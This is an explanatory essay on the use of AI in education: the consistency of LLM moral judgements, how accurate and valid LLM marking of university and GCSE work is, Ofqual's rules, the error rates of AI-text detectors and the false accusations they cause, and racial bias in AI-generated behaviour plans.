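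Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used the same stories with eight newer models and got a more encouraging result. They also asked the models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions (irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories), and measured how similar the lists were in meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. Distractions often changed the number of features on a list, but seemingly not the substance. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score highly by giving vague lists that would fit almost any case.

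The two studies are compatible because one tested models' verdicts and the other tested which considerations they identify. A model could list Leo's swearing, the three warnings and his clean record every time, yet recommend a detention on some runs and a suspension on others. Together with the checklists, this suggests that current models are good at identifying what matters but much less dependable at deciding what to do about it. Lazar is an author of both optimistic studies, so they are not fully independent.

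### Sticking to one moral theory

Verdicts might waver because a model reasons from duty in one answer and from consequences in the next. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out. They wrote four scenarios and asked three questions about each in the language of a single theory, then looked for logical contradictions between a model's answers. One scenario was about lying to a mother with dementia, who keeps forgetting that her husband has died. With questions about duty, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers to that scenario conflicted (78%). The average over all four scenarios was 25% for duty and 19% for consequences. (The paper's table prints 22% for consequences, which doesn't match its own rows.)

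These figures deserve little weight. The three models were fairly small, and the questions weren't really equivalent, because one stressed the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The standard for consistency was also very strict. One pair counted as a conflict even though both answers said that the matter was complex and that lying could be compassionate. The scenario most like Leo's is about whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules. It produced no conflicts when the questions were about duty and three out of nine when they were about consequences.

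Training can make a model more consistent without making its judgement better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own scores for its moral arguments. Swapping the order of the options reversed the model's verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before the training and 6.6% after it. But the training hardly changed the model's habit of siding with whoever told the story and switching sides when the other party told it, which occurred in 45.3% of cases before and 44.0% after. A model like that might back either the teacher or Leo, depending on who describes what happened, and in practice the teacher is usually the one who asks.

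### Are people any steadier?

People's moral judgements also depend on how they come across a case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites research in which people's judgements shifted with how the outcome was framed, how emotional the story was and how close they were to those involved. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics question how reliable such experiments are. A teacher who has just been sworn at isn't a neutral judge of Leo either. If teachers' judgements are as unstable as chatbots', instability isn't a reason to prefer the teacher.

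Most of the studies above didn't give people the same test, so they can't answer this question. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, came closer by comparing six models with lay people and philosophers. The models did better than the lay people on tidy cases, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were buried in detail. Newer models might well do better, since the eight that listed features consistently did so despite similar distractions, but that study didn't compare them with people.

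A direct comparison would give teachers and models the same discipline cases. Each case would come in two wordings with identical facts, and in a third version with one important fact changed, for example that the teacher had insulted Leo first. Each teacher would read one randomly chosen version of each case, and each model would answer every version many times. Researchers could then compare how much the share of suspensions changed between versions. Without the third version, a judge who suspended everybody would look perfectly consistent. If the wording affected the models less than it affected the teachers, and the important fact affected the models at least as much, instability would no longer be an argument for leaving the decision to a teacher.

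## Can a machine award marks fairly?

Researchers have compared models with people more directly in marking than in discipline. Universities and exam companies hold thousands of scripts that people have marked, so researchers can have a model mark the same scripts and check how closely the marks agree. But close agreement doesn't make the marks fair, because giving a mark is an ethical decision as well as a measurement.

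Suppose one history essay has an original argument but ignores half of the question, and another covers everything without saying anything new. A marker who puts the first essay ahead has decided that originality matters more than coverage, and the student who comes second may lose a university place. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published by the exams regulator Ofqual in January 2026, describes England's national exams as part of a social contract, in which students sit the tests on the promise that employers and universities will respect the results. It also cites research that treats marking as a "values-based activity", in which examiners draw on educational and cultural values as well as their knowledge of the subject.

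Some marks take more judgement than others. Writing a multiple-choice question and its answer key takes judgement, but anyone who can read the key can do the marking. With a points-based mark scheme, the marker looks for particular facts or steps. With a levels-based scheme, which is common for essays, the marker decides which of several described standards best fits the work. A machine that marks multiple-choice tests takes over a clerical job, while one that marks essays also has to weigh originality against coverage, or arrive at similar marks by another method.

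### Reliability and validity

Marking is reliable if repeated or independent marking of the same work gives the same result, and valid if the mark reflects what it is meant to measure.

A program that gave history essays one mark for every 50 words would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same essay the same mark every time. But its marks would not be a valid measure of historical understanding, since 1,200 words of nonsense would score 24 marks and 600 words of sound argument only 12. The marks might still agree fairly well with a teacher's, because students who know more tend to write more.

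Williamson says that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a machine's marks are valid. A program can predict a teacher's mark from features that no teacher would accept as reasons for it. An exam board would also need evidence about what the marks depend on, whether they are equally valid for different groups of students, and how students would change their work to suit the machine.

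Validity is even harder to show for soft skills, such as teamwork and perseverance, because there is no answer key. A program could rate teamwork from the transcript of a group project by counting how often each pupil spoke. The ratings would be perfectly reliable, but a pupil who spoke once, to bring in a classmate the others were ignoring, would score near the bottom. Teachers' ratings would be a poor check on the program if teachers also favoured talkative pupils. A low rating for perseverance also comes across as a judgement of a pupil's character, so a school should want stronger evidence for it than for a spelling mark.

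### Three models mark 761 assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham, all of which staff had already marked as part of a degree. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same assignments out of 100. The models had no special training and saw no examples of marked work, so the test resembled a lecturer pasting an essay into a chatbot.

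The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three versions of each of three ingredients:

- **Criteria:** none, a short description of the grade boundaries, or the university's full marking criteria.
- **Expected marks:** nothing, the usual spread of grades, or the usual spread plus a warning that models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
- **Procedure:** give a mark directly, score each criterion separately, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

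They used 153 of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model, and tested the models on the other 608.

Their main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It takes the squared differences between two markers' marks and compares them with the differences that chance would produce if each marker gave out the same set of marks at random:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

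If the average squared difference is 40, and chance would produce 100, kappa is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. Identical marks give 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, one difference of 10 marks counts as much as a hundred differences of one mark.

For each university, the table shows the best result from any single model or any method of combining the three models. The rank correlation measures only whether the machine and the staff put the assignments in the same order.

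| University | Kappa | Rank correlation | Same degree class as staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 0.679 | 63.2% |
| Nottingham | 0.420 | 0.481 | 56.5% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 | 0.433 | 36.8% |

Cambridge's marks were concentrated in the 60s, where the models did best, but this explains little of the gap between the universities. The average error of the combined marks was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues calculate that the different mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of those points. Even for work that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could lie in the assignments, the students' writing or the staff's own marking. A university that relied on Cambridge's results could badly misjudge how well the models would mark its own students'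 work.

No prompt was best for all three models. Including the full marking criteria in the prompt made Gemini's marks about 1.3 points less accurate on average and made almost no difference to the other two models' marks. This is awkward for a university that tells students its criteria determine their marks, because a model that marks just as well without the criteria may not be applying them when it has them.

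### A strong student and a weak one

The marks from all three models clustered around the low 60s. When staff put two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart.

Consider two invented students, one whose essay got 75 from staff and one whose essay got 45. In the British system, 70 and above is a First, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third. Staff marks in the test averaged about 63.5, and the models' combined marks averaged 60.9. For every point that staff went above or below their average, the combined mark moved by about 0.27 points. The machine would therefore typically give:

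- the strong essay 60.9 + 0.27 × (75 − 63.5) = 64
- the weak essay 60.9 + 0.27 × (45 − 63.5) = 56

The strong student drops from a First to an upper second, and the weak one rises from a Third to a lower second. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 8. The strong student has an obvious grievance. The weak student gets a higher mark but may never learn that the essay was poor, and anyone who relies on the degree class will think the two students are more alike than they are.

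A second human marker would also reduce the gap somewhat, because very high and very low marks are partly luck. Corsi and colleagues use a range of 0.47 to 0.93 for the correlation between human markers. If two markers spread their marks equally, essays that the first put 30 points apart would be about 14 points apart for the second at the lowest correlation and about 28 at the highest. The machine therefore narrowed the gap more than a second human marker would, even at the lowest correlation.

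The models' tendency to squeeze marks into a narrow range was hard to remove. Warning them about it made none of them more accurate. Claude was too harsh overall, so adding 3.9 points to all its marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7, but this did not widen their range. Stretching the marks to match the usual spread raised the average error to 7.6, because it also enlarged the model's mistakes about individual essays.

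Averaging the three models' marks didn't help much either, as the result was about as accurate as the best single model. Universities sometimes use a second marker in the hope that two people's errors will partly cancel out, but these models tended to err in the same direction. All three marked too high, or all three too low, on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. The models' marks also agreed most with each other at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with staff marks. A lecturer who checks one chatbot's mark against another's may therefore find that the two agree when both are wrong.

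The models were very consistent, however. When the researchers had them mark 165 assignments five times with the same prompt, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of the assignments, depending on the model. Like the program that counts words, they were highly reliable, but reliability is weak evidence that marks are valid.

### What the models rewarded

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary and the complexity of its sentences. Staff marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' combined marks to 20. The features and the student's university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in staff marks.

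Both staff and models gave higher marks to longer, more informative assignments with a richer vocabulary, but this pattern was stronger in the models. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable relationship with marks from staff.

The real contrast is probably smaller than the gap between 38.5% and 11.1%. Averaging three models removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to predict, though the figure for each model alone was still between 32% and 37%. Human marks also contain more random variation, which no list of features could explain. At Nottingham, fewer than half of the features were more strongly related to the machine's marks than to the staff's. A correlation also can't show that long sentences caused the models to give high marks, since students who write them may also argue better.

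If the models do reward style, they will disadvantage some students more than others. A student writing in a second language may understand the psychology well but lose marks for expressing it in short, plain sentences. Once students learn which style scores well, they can also have a chatbot produce it. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham (2026), also raises a concern about race, citing a study in which a scoring algorithm seemed to treat racial and ethnic groups differently.

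### How well do human markers agree?

In some subjects, human markers often disagree with each other, so they set a low standard for a machine to meet. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and was lower on some optional ones. In a 1990 study of university exam answers, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. These figures are old, and they are correlations, so they shouldn't be compared with the kappas. The rank correlations are a better comparison. Cambridge's 0.679 is well within the human range, Nottingham's 0.481 is just inside it, and Manchester Metropolitan's 0.433 is below it.

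The study has no second human mark for the same assignments, so it can't show whether another lecturer would have done better than the models. Staff marks at Manchester Metropolitan might be unusually hard for anyone to predict.

Better evidence comes from school exams, and it favours the machines. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The researchers gave models the question, the mark scheme and the answer, including images of handwritten work, and asked them for a mark.

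| Subject | Agreement between the two examiners (kappa) | Best model's average agreement with each examiner (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A model can agree with both examiners more than they agree with each other, because each examiner makes some errors and the two make different ones. A marker who always gave the consensus mark would avoid both sets of errors. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, such a marker would score about 0.81 in English, the square root of 0.65. The best model's 0.75 is fairly close to that, which suggests that it was nearer to the consensus than a typical single examiner was. The models were also cheap, at $1 to $120 per 1,000 papers.

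These results call for caution because all three researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers. The English results rest on only eight questions, and the table shows only the best-performing model in each subject. The researchers report whether each model was harsh or lenient with English essays on average, but not whether it undervalued the best essays and overvalued the worst, though kappas this high would be unlikely if it had done so severely.

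The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A GCSE question comes with a detailed mark scheme, and many carry only a few marks. A university essay is marked against broader criteria, and two good ones may have little in common. Fox and colleagues also used some newer models. The studies make a good case that models can mark structured exam answers about as consistently as examiners do, but they give little support for leaving degree essays to a chatbot.

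### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Models may judge writing better when they compare two pieces than when they give each piece a mark. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, first asked models to mark each piece separately. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with the human consensus. The company then turned to comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces and picks the better one. A statistical model combines thousands of these choices into a scale, on which a piece scores highly if it beats other strong pieces.

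No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, which it says is enough for people to see every piece twice. If each piece appears in 20 comparisons, teachers make two of them. In ordinary marking, usually only one person reads each piece. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the company has used its blend of human and AI judgement on nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16.

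In an early trial with 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school, AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions by human judges. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of that age group. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the AI came fairly close to the human rate, although the two figures come from different assessments and agreement depends on how similar the paired pieces are. Research School Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking’s AI tool* reports slightly lower agreement in history, at 77%.

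The Research School Network also reports that the biggest errors in the trials came from human bias, particularly about handwriting. AI transcription puts every pupil's work in the same type, so untidy handwriting is less likely to count against a good argument. Teachers save a lot of time too. No More Marking says they spend 7 to 14 minutes in total on each assessment. These figures come from the company itself or a sympathetic school network, but schools can check them because teachers and AI judge some of the same work.

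One of the problems Corsi and colleagues found was that models squeezed marks towards 61. Comparative judgement avoids this because the model only picks the better of two essays. It could still pick an essay with elaborate sentences over one with better ideas, and the modest rank correlations at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan show that models can also put essays in the wrong order. Someone still has to decide how good an essay must be to pass, because a ranking doesn't set a pass mark.

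### Why Ofqual won't let AI mark alone

Exam boards in England may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make a machine's marks unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) quotes the regulator's definition of an assessor, which begins with "a person". Better technology could resolve the concern about accuracy, but a program would still not meet that definition. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach remains the same, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

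The regulator is more welcoming to AI as a check on human marking. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls it promising for quality assurance and for training markers. In one design that Williamson describes, a person and a machine mark the same script separately, and a second person looks at it if the marks are far apart. The first marker never sees the machine's mark, so it can't influence her. (Asking a teacher to approve a mark that the machine has already given is a different arrangement, with problems of its own.)

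A machine that squeezed marks towards the middle would be poor at checking examiners' marks. Its marks would differ most from accurate ones on the best and worst scripts, so it would send many correctly marked scripts for review. It might also miss the error when a tired examiner gave an excellent script a mediocre mark. An exam board would have to measure how often these errors happen before it relied on the checks.

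Appeals are another difficulty. Students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a human review. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Bauckham told a committee of MPs this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also said students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark.

Human markers can't fully explain their marks either, as Williamson accepts. But a reviewer can reread the script, apply the mark scheme and defend or change the mark, and could do the same if a machine had marked it. Deciding what to do about everyone else's marks is harder. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every script if a reviewer found a machine error that nobody could explain. A flawed model could affect far more students than one careless examiner, even a whole year group, as England's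 exam algorithm did in 2020.

Appeals would also correct only some of the marks squeezed toward the middle. The student who got 64 for a First-class essay has a reason to appeal, but the one who got 56 for a Third-class essay has none. Strong students who didn't know they could appeal, or couldn't afford to, would keep the wrong mark.

People who favour automation say the regulator holds machines to a higher standard than examiners. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that examiners get tired and that their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and statistical checks. The association, a professional body whose members include technology suppliers, describes a project in which AI agreed with more than 91% of benchmark marks and referred answers to people when its confidence was low. Such referrals are useful only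 if a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. Corsi and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence in each mark was uninformative.

Williamson accepts that policy could change. She says there are principled arguments for allowing AI marking in important exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. She also notes that automated essay scoring is already well established in the graduate admissions test GRE and the English test TOEFL. But she wants evidence about the particular exam and the students who take it. The GCSE results are a step towards such evidence, though they come from a company's mock papers and do not compare groups of students.

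### What students think

Students accept some uses of AI to judge their work. Corsi and colleagues say students routinely ask chatbots to criticise drafts and estimate how good an essay is. Students can ignore such an estimate, but not a mark on their record. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, a report on what appears to be the same project, found that students and staff regard human contact and judgement as fundamental.

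Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observes that students, parents and the public tolerate random marking errors more readily than bias. Newton argues that this is because random errors do not reflect prejudice against anyone.

Random errors are also preferable in practice because they mostly cancel out over many essays if they are independent. Suppose a student hands in 20 essays over her degree, each worth 75, and human markers are typically off by 6 points in either direction. If their errors are independent, her average will typically be wrong by a little over one point. If a machine takes 8 points off every essay because it pulls high marks towards the middle, her average will be 67, and she will miss her First.

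## Should software decide who is accused, punished or marked as at risk?

A student can often make up for an unfair mark on one essay in the next, but a false accusation of cheating is harder to put right, because it can hold up a degree and leave the student trying to prove they wrote a piece of work months earlier. Software now plays a part in such accusations, drafts plans for pupils who misbehave, and lists the students most likely to fail. The harm from a mistake depends heavily on what the school or university does next.

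### How a detector reaches its verdict

An AI-text detector gives a piece of writing a score and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. Language models favour likely words, so GPTZero is more likely to label predictable prose as AI-written. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, trained on examples to tell human writing from AI writing.

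Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show a panel the source that a student copied, an AI detector can only report that an essay's style resembles AI writing. The panel therefore has nothing to compare with the essay, and an accused student has nothing specific to rebut.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. A higher one protects more honest students but lets more AI-written work through. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution first decide what share of human writing it is willing to flag wrongly, such as 0.5%, and then set the threshold to match. How many false accusations to risk is an ethical decision, and a university that keeps the supplier's default setting leaves that decision to the supplier.

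### Error rates on human writing

Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a good test of AI detectors, because AI almost certainly didn't write it. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, fiction, reviews and résumés, while Epoch AI used 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used old applications to an American master's programme in public policy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) included 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

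The table shows how much of this human writing each detector wrongly flagged.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (range across genres) | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues (share of applicants) | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

These rates are low. Isley and colleagues counted applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay out of five or more, so the rate per essay was even lower. However, they counted only GPTZero's most confident verdicts. Including its less confident ones and its "mixed" label, for essays that seem part human and part AI, raised the error rate per essay about tenfold. Error rates vary by detector too. Jabarian and Imas also tried a free one, based on a model called RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human writing, depending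 on the genre.

None of the four studies used ordinary coursework, and none tested the detector made by Turnitin, whose plagiarism software is widely used in universities. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit each genre after seeing the results, which makes the detectors look more accurate. Epoch AI's clean results don't rule out occasional errors, because a detector that wrongly flags one passage in 200 would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 495 passages without a mistake.

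Earlier research suggested that detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. The University of Waterloo in Canada gave this as one of its reasons for dropping Turnitin's detector (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Isley and colleagues found no such bias against international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Newer detectors may have overcome the problem, but these were applicants to a competitive master's programme, who probably write better English than many first-year students.

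### Who gets caught

AI-text detectors catch careless cheats much more often than careful ones. When Epoch AI gave language models a simple prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 resulting passages. When it showed the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. In scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

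A student can also put an AI-written essay through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to fool detectors. When Karr and colleagues put AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still performed well against a different humaniser, so the newer result may not last either.

Honest students who let a chatbot tidy their prose run a greater risk of being flagged. Karr and colleagues told a language model to rewrite human abstracts to improve their wording. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. These edits went beyond correcting grammar, but *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that even after "extremely minor" edits by a small language model, Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero 65%.

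A detector can't show whether the rules allowed a writer to polish text with AI, and detectors vary in how they classify polished text. In tests on academic peer reviews, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram classed 75% of AI-polished human reviews as human, while GPTZero classed only 10.5% as human. Two universities with the same rule but different detectors could treat the same essay very differently.

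Students writing in a second language have the most to gain from this kind of help. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues studied, 69% of international applicants had at least one essay flagged as mainly AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. The programme banned all use of AI, so most of these flags were probably correct. International students would therefore be accused more often than domestic students even if a detector made no mistakes, and a university should consider that when it decides what to ban.

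### From an error rate to an accusation

A 1% error rate means that the detector flags one in every 100 honest essays. It doesn't mean that 99 of every 100 accused students are guilty, because the share of flagged essays that are honest also depends on how common cheating is.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A university runs 1,000 essays through it.

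| | If 100 are AI-written | If 10 are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 (1% of 900) | 9.9 (1% of 990) |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 10% | 55% |

The general formula is:

share of flagged essays that are honest = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Here p is the share of essays that are AI-written, f is the share of honest essays the detector flags, and d is the share of AI-written essays it flags. A better detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If only 10 in 1,000 essays were AI-written, lowering f from 1% to 0.3% would still leave 27% of the flagged essays honest.

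Turnitin's figures suggest that the first column is often closer to the truth. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that the company found some AI use in 53.6% of submissions from Australian universities and colleges between October 2025 and April 2026, and that 10% of submissions were more than 80% AI-written. These figures come from a detector, so they include its mistakes. The rate will also be much lower in some courses, such as those where students write in class.

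Even a small error rate can produce many false flags across a university. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors at Washington State University, calculates that an error rate of 1% would have produced almost 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work the university checked in one semester. That assumes students wrote all of them; if 10% were AI-written, there would have been about 1,337. At the same rate, a student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. If something in the student's style triggered the detector, the same person might be flagged repeatedly.

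### How much evidence is enough?

In *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, Washington State University tells instructors to gather evidence, try to meet the student, and report a violation if they find it "more likely than not". The student can then appeal to a hearing board.

In the first column of the table, a flag alone would easily meet this standard, because about 90% of flagged essays are AI-written. A university that punished students on the flag alone would still punish 9 honest students. In the second column, the same flag would not meet the standard, because only 45% of flagged essays are AI-written. An instructor who doesn't know how common cheating is in a course can't tell which column applies.

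A second, independent piece of evidence can greatly reduce the share of honest students among the suspects. Suppose the instructor asks each flagged student in the second column to explain the essay, and that 80% of those who used AI can't, along with 10% of the honest ones, who may be nervous. (Both percentages are invented.) About 6.4 of the 8 AI users and 1 of the 9.9 honest students would fail to explain it, so honest students would make up 13% of the remaining suspects, down from 55%.

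A second detector would probably help less. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero both tended to give higher scores to texts with a lot of long words and academic vocabulary. If an honest student's formal style misled one detector, it could well mislead the other.

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) similarly advises exam boards in England to use detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants", and to consider false positives, false negatives and how people interpret the results. The advice creates no new rules. It also warns that moderators who concentrate on finding AI may neglect the rest of their work.

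Much of the advice is about making accusations less necessary. Boards can supervise students more closely, restrict their devices, or replace an assessment they can't protect. A student without internet access can't show how well they research a topic online, but an honest student who writes an essay under supervision doesn't have to prove who wrote it.

### What happened at Australian Catholic University

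*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes what can happen when a university treats a score as more than a reason to investigate. Internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but didn't say how many students it had wrongly accused.

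One of them was Madeleine, a nursing student on her final placement. The university took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld". She believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. In another case, a report marked 84% of a student paramedic's essay as AI-written. That figure estimates how much of the essay came from AI, but a reader could easily mistake it for an 84% chance that he cheated. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

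The university said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Bergin cites emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true, because the university could open a case based on a score and dismiss it later. The dismissal rule does little for a student if the university takes months to look at the case. Turnitin warns universities not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student.

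Staff also asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories, which are better evidence than a detector's score. But if a university demands these records from everyone the detector flags, students have to prove their innocence, and those who write in one sitting or on paper may have little to show.

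Investigations can do harm even when they end well. In *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, White and Curtis (2026) advise universities to keep investigations short and offer accused students counselling.

Australian Catholic University switched the detector off in March 2025. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026, after a period in which a third of its hearing-board cases about AI ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some staff objected. A post on the faculty senate's website, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complains that the change came mid-semester without warning, and that unauthorised AI use is a serious problem in online and writing-heavy courses.

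### Suspicion without a detector

If a university bans detectors, lecturers will still suspect students, and they may be worse than the detectors at telling who used AI. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays they leaned towards calling AI-written, GPTZero had classed about a third as human-written. The comparison somewhat favours GPTZero, because its classifications were also used as the right answers, but its low error rate on old applications suggests that most of them were correct.

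The master's programme banned AI but did not screen essays or systematically investigate applicants. Even so, Isley and colleagues found that each essay GPTZero flagged was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of admission, after adjusting for essay quality and hundreds of other characteristics. Other differences between applicants might explain some of this drop. But in the experiment, the officers also gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, whether or not GPTZero flagged them. Honest applicants who write like a chatbot may therefore lose places too, without being told they are under suspicion.

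The best argument for keeping a good detector is that its error rate is measurable and a low score could reassure a lecturer who suspects an honest student. To get that benefit, a university would have to let a low score count in the student's favour and make sure that staff talk to a student with a high score before bringing a charge.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Detectors assess whether a student broke a rule. AI teacher assistants go further by suggesting how to respond to a pupil's behaviour. In Common Sense Media's test, their suggestions were more punitive for pupils with Black-sounding names.

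The differences between the quoted plans are subtle, and a teacher could reasonably use any of them. Chalkbeat reports that Google's Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to Annie's aggression, along with steady positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it suggested setting clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement.

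Google and MagicSchool's failure to reproduce the result doesn't rule out bias, because a test with 50 plans per group reliably detects only large differences. Suppose a tool includes a punitive step in 10 of 50 plans for one group and 15 of 50 for the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than a quarter of the time, so one test could easily show a real bias of this size and the next could miss it. The companies may also have used different prompts or a newer version of the model. A convincing test would use thousands of plans and have people rate them without seeing the names.

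MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, the clue to race that Common Sense Media varied. Leaving names out might not remove every clue, since a description of a pupil's home, speech or neighbourhood can also suggest race.

### Are teachers less biased?

Black pupils in the United States already face higher suspension rates than white pupils, and Chalkbeat notes that they more often receive harsh punishments for subjective offences such as "disruptive behavior". These figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from teachers' bias, because the pupils also attend different schools and live in different circumstances.

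Experiments can isolate the effect of a pupil's name. In *Two Strikes*, Okonofua and Eberhardt (2015) asked American teachers to read about a pupil who twice misbehaved in minor ways. Some teachers saw a name common among Black Americans, and others saw one common among white Americans. The name made little difference after the first incident. After the second, teachers who saw a Black-sounding name were more troubled, wanted a harsher punishment and were more likely to see the two incidents as part of a pattern.

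These results mean that a school can't avoid bias by leaving discipline to its staff. They don't show whether teachers are more or less biased than the software, because the teachers rated how severe a punishment should be, while the AI tools wrote plans. To compare them, both would have to judge the same incidents.

Software is easier to test and correct than a teacher. A district can run the same incident through it a thousand times with different names, and can remove the names before entering the incident. A teacher who has taught a pupil all year can't forget who he is. But one biased product could affect pupils in thousands of schools, and an update could bring back a bias that last year's test had ruled out.

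Software could also make a teacher's bias worse. If a behaviour-tracking program shows Kareem's past incidents next to the new one, his teacher may be more likely to see a pattern. The past incidents are still relevant, since a pupil who has had three warnings should probably be treated differently from one who has had none. A school could have teachers write down what happened and how serious it was before they see the pupil's record.

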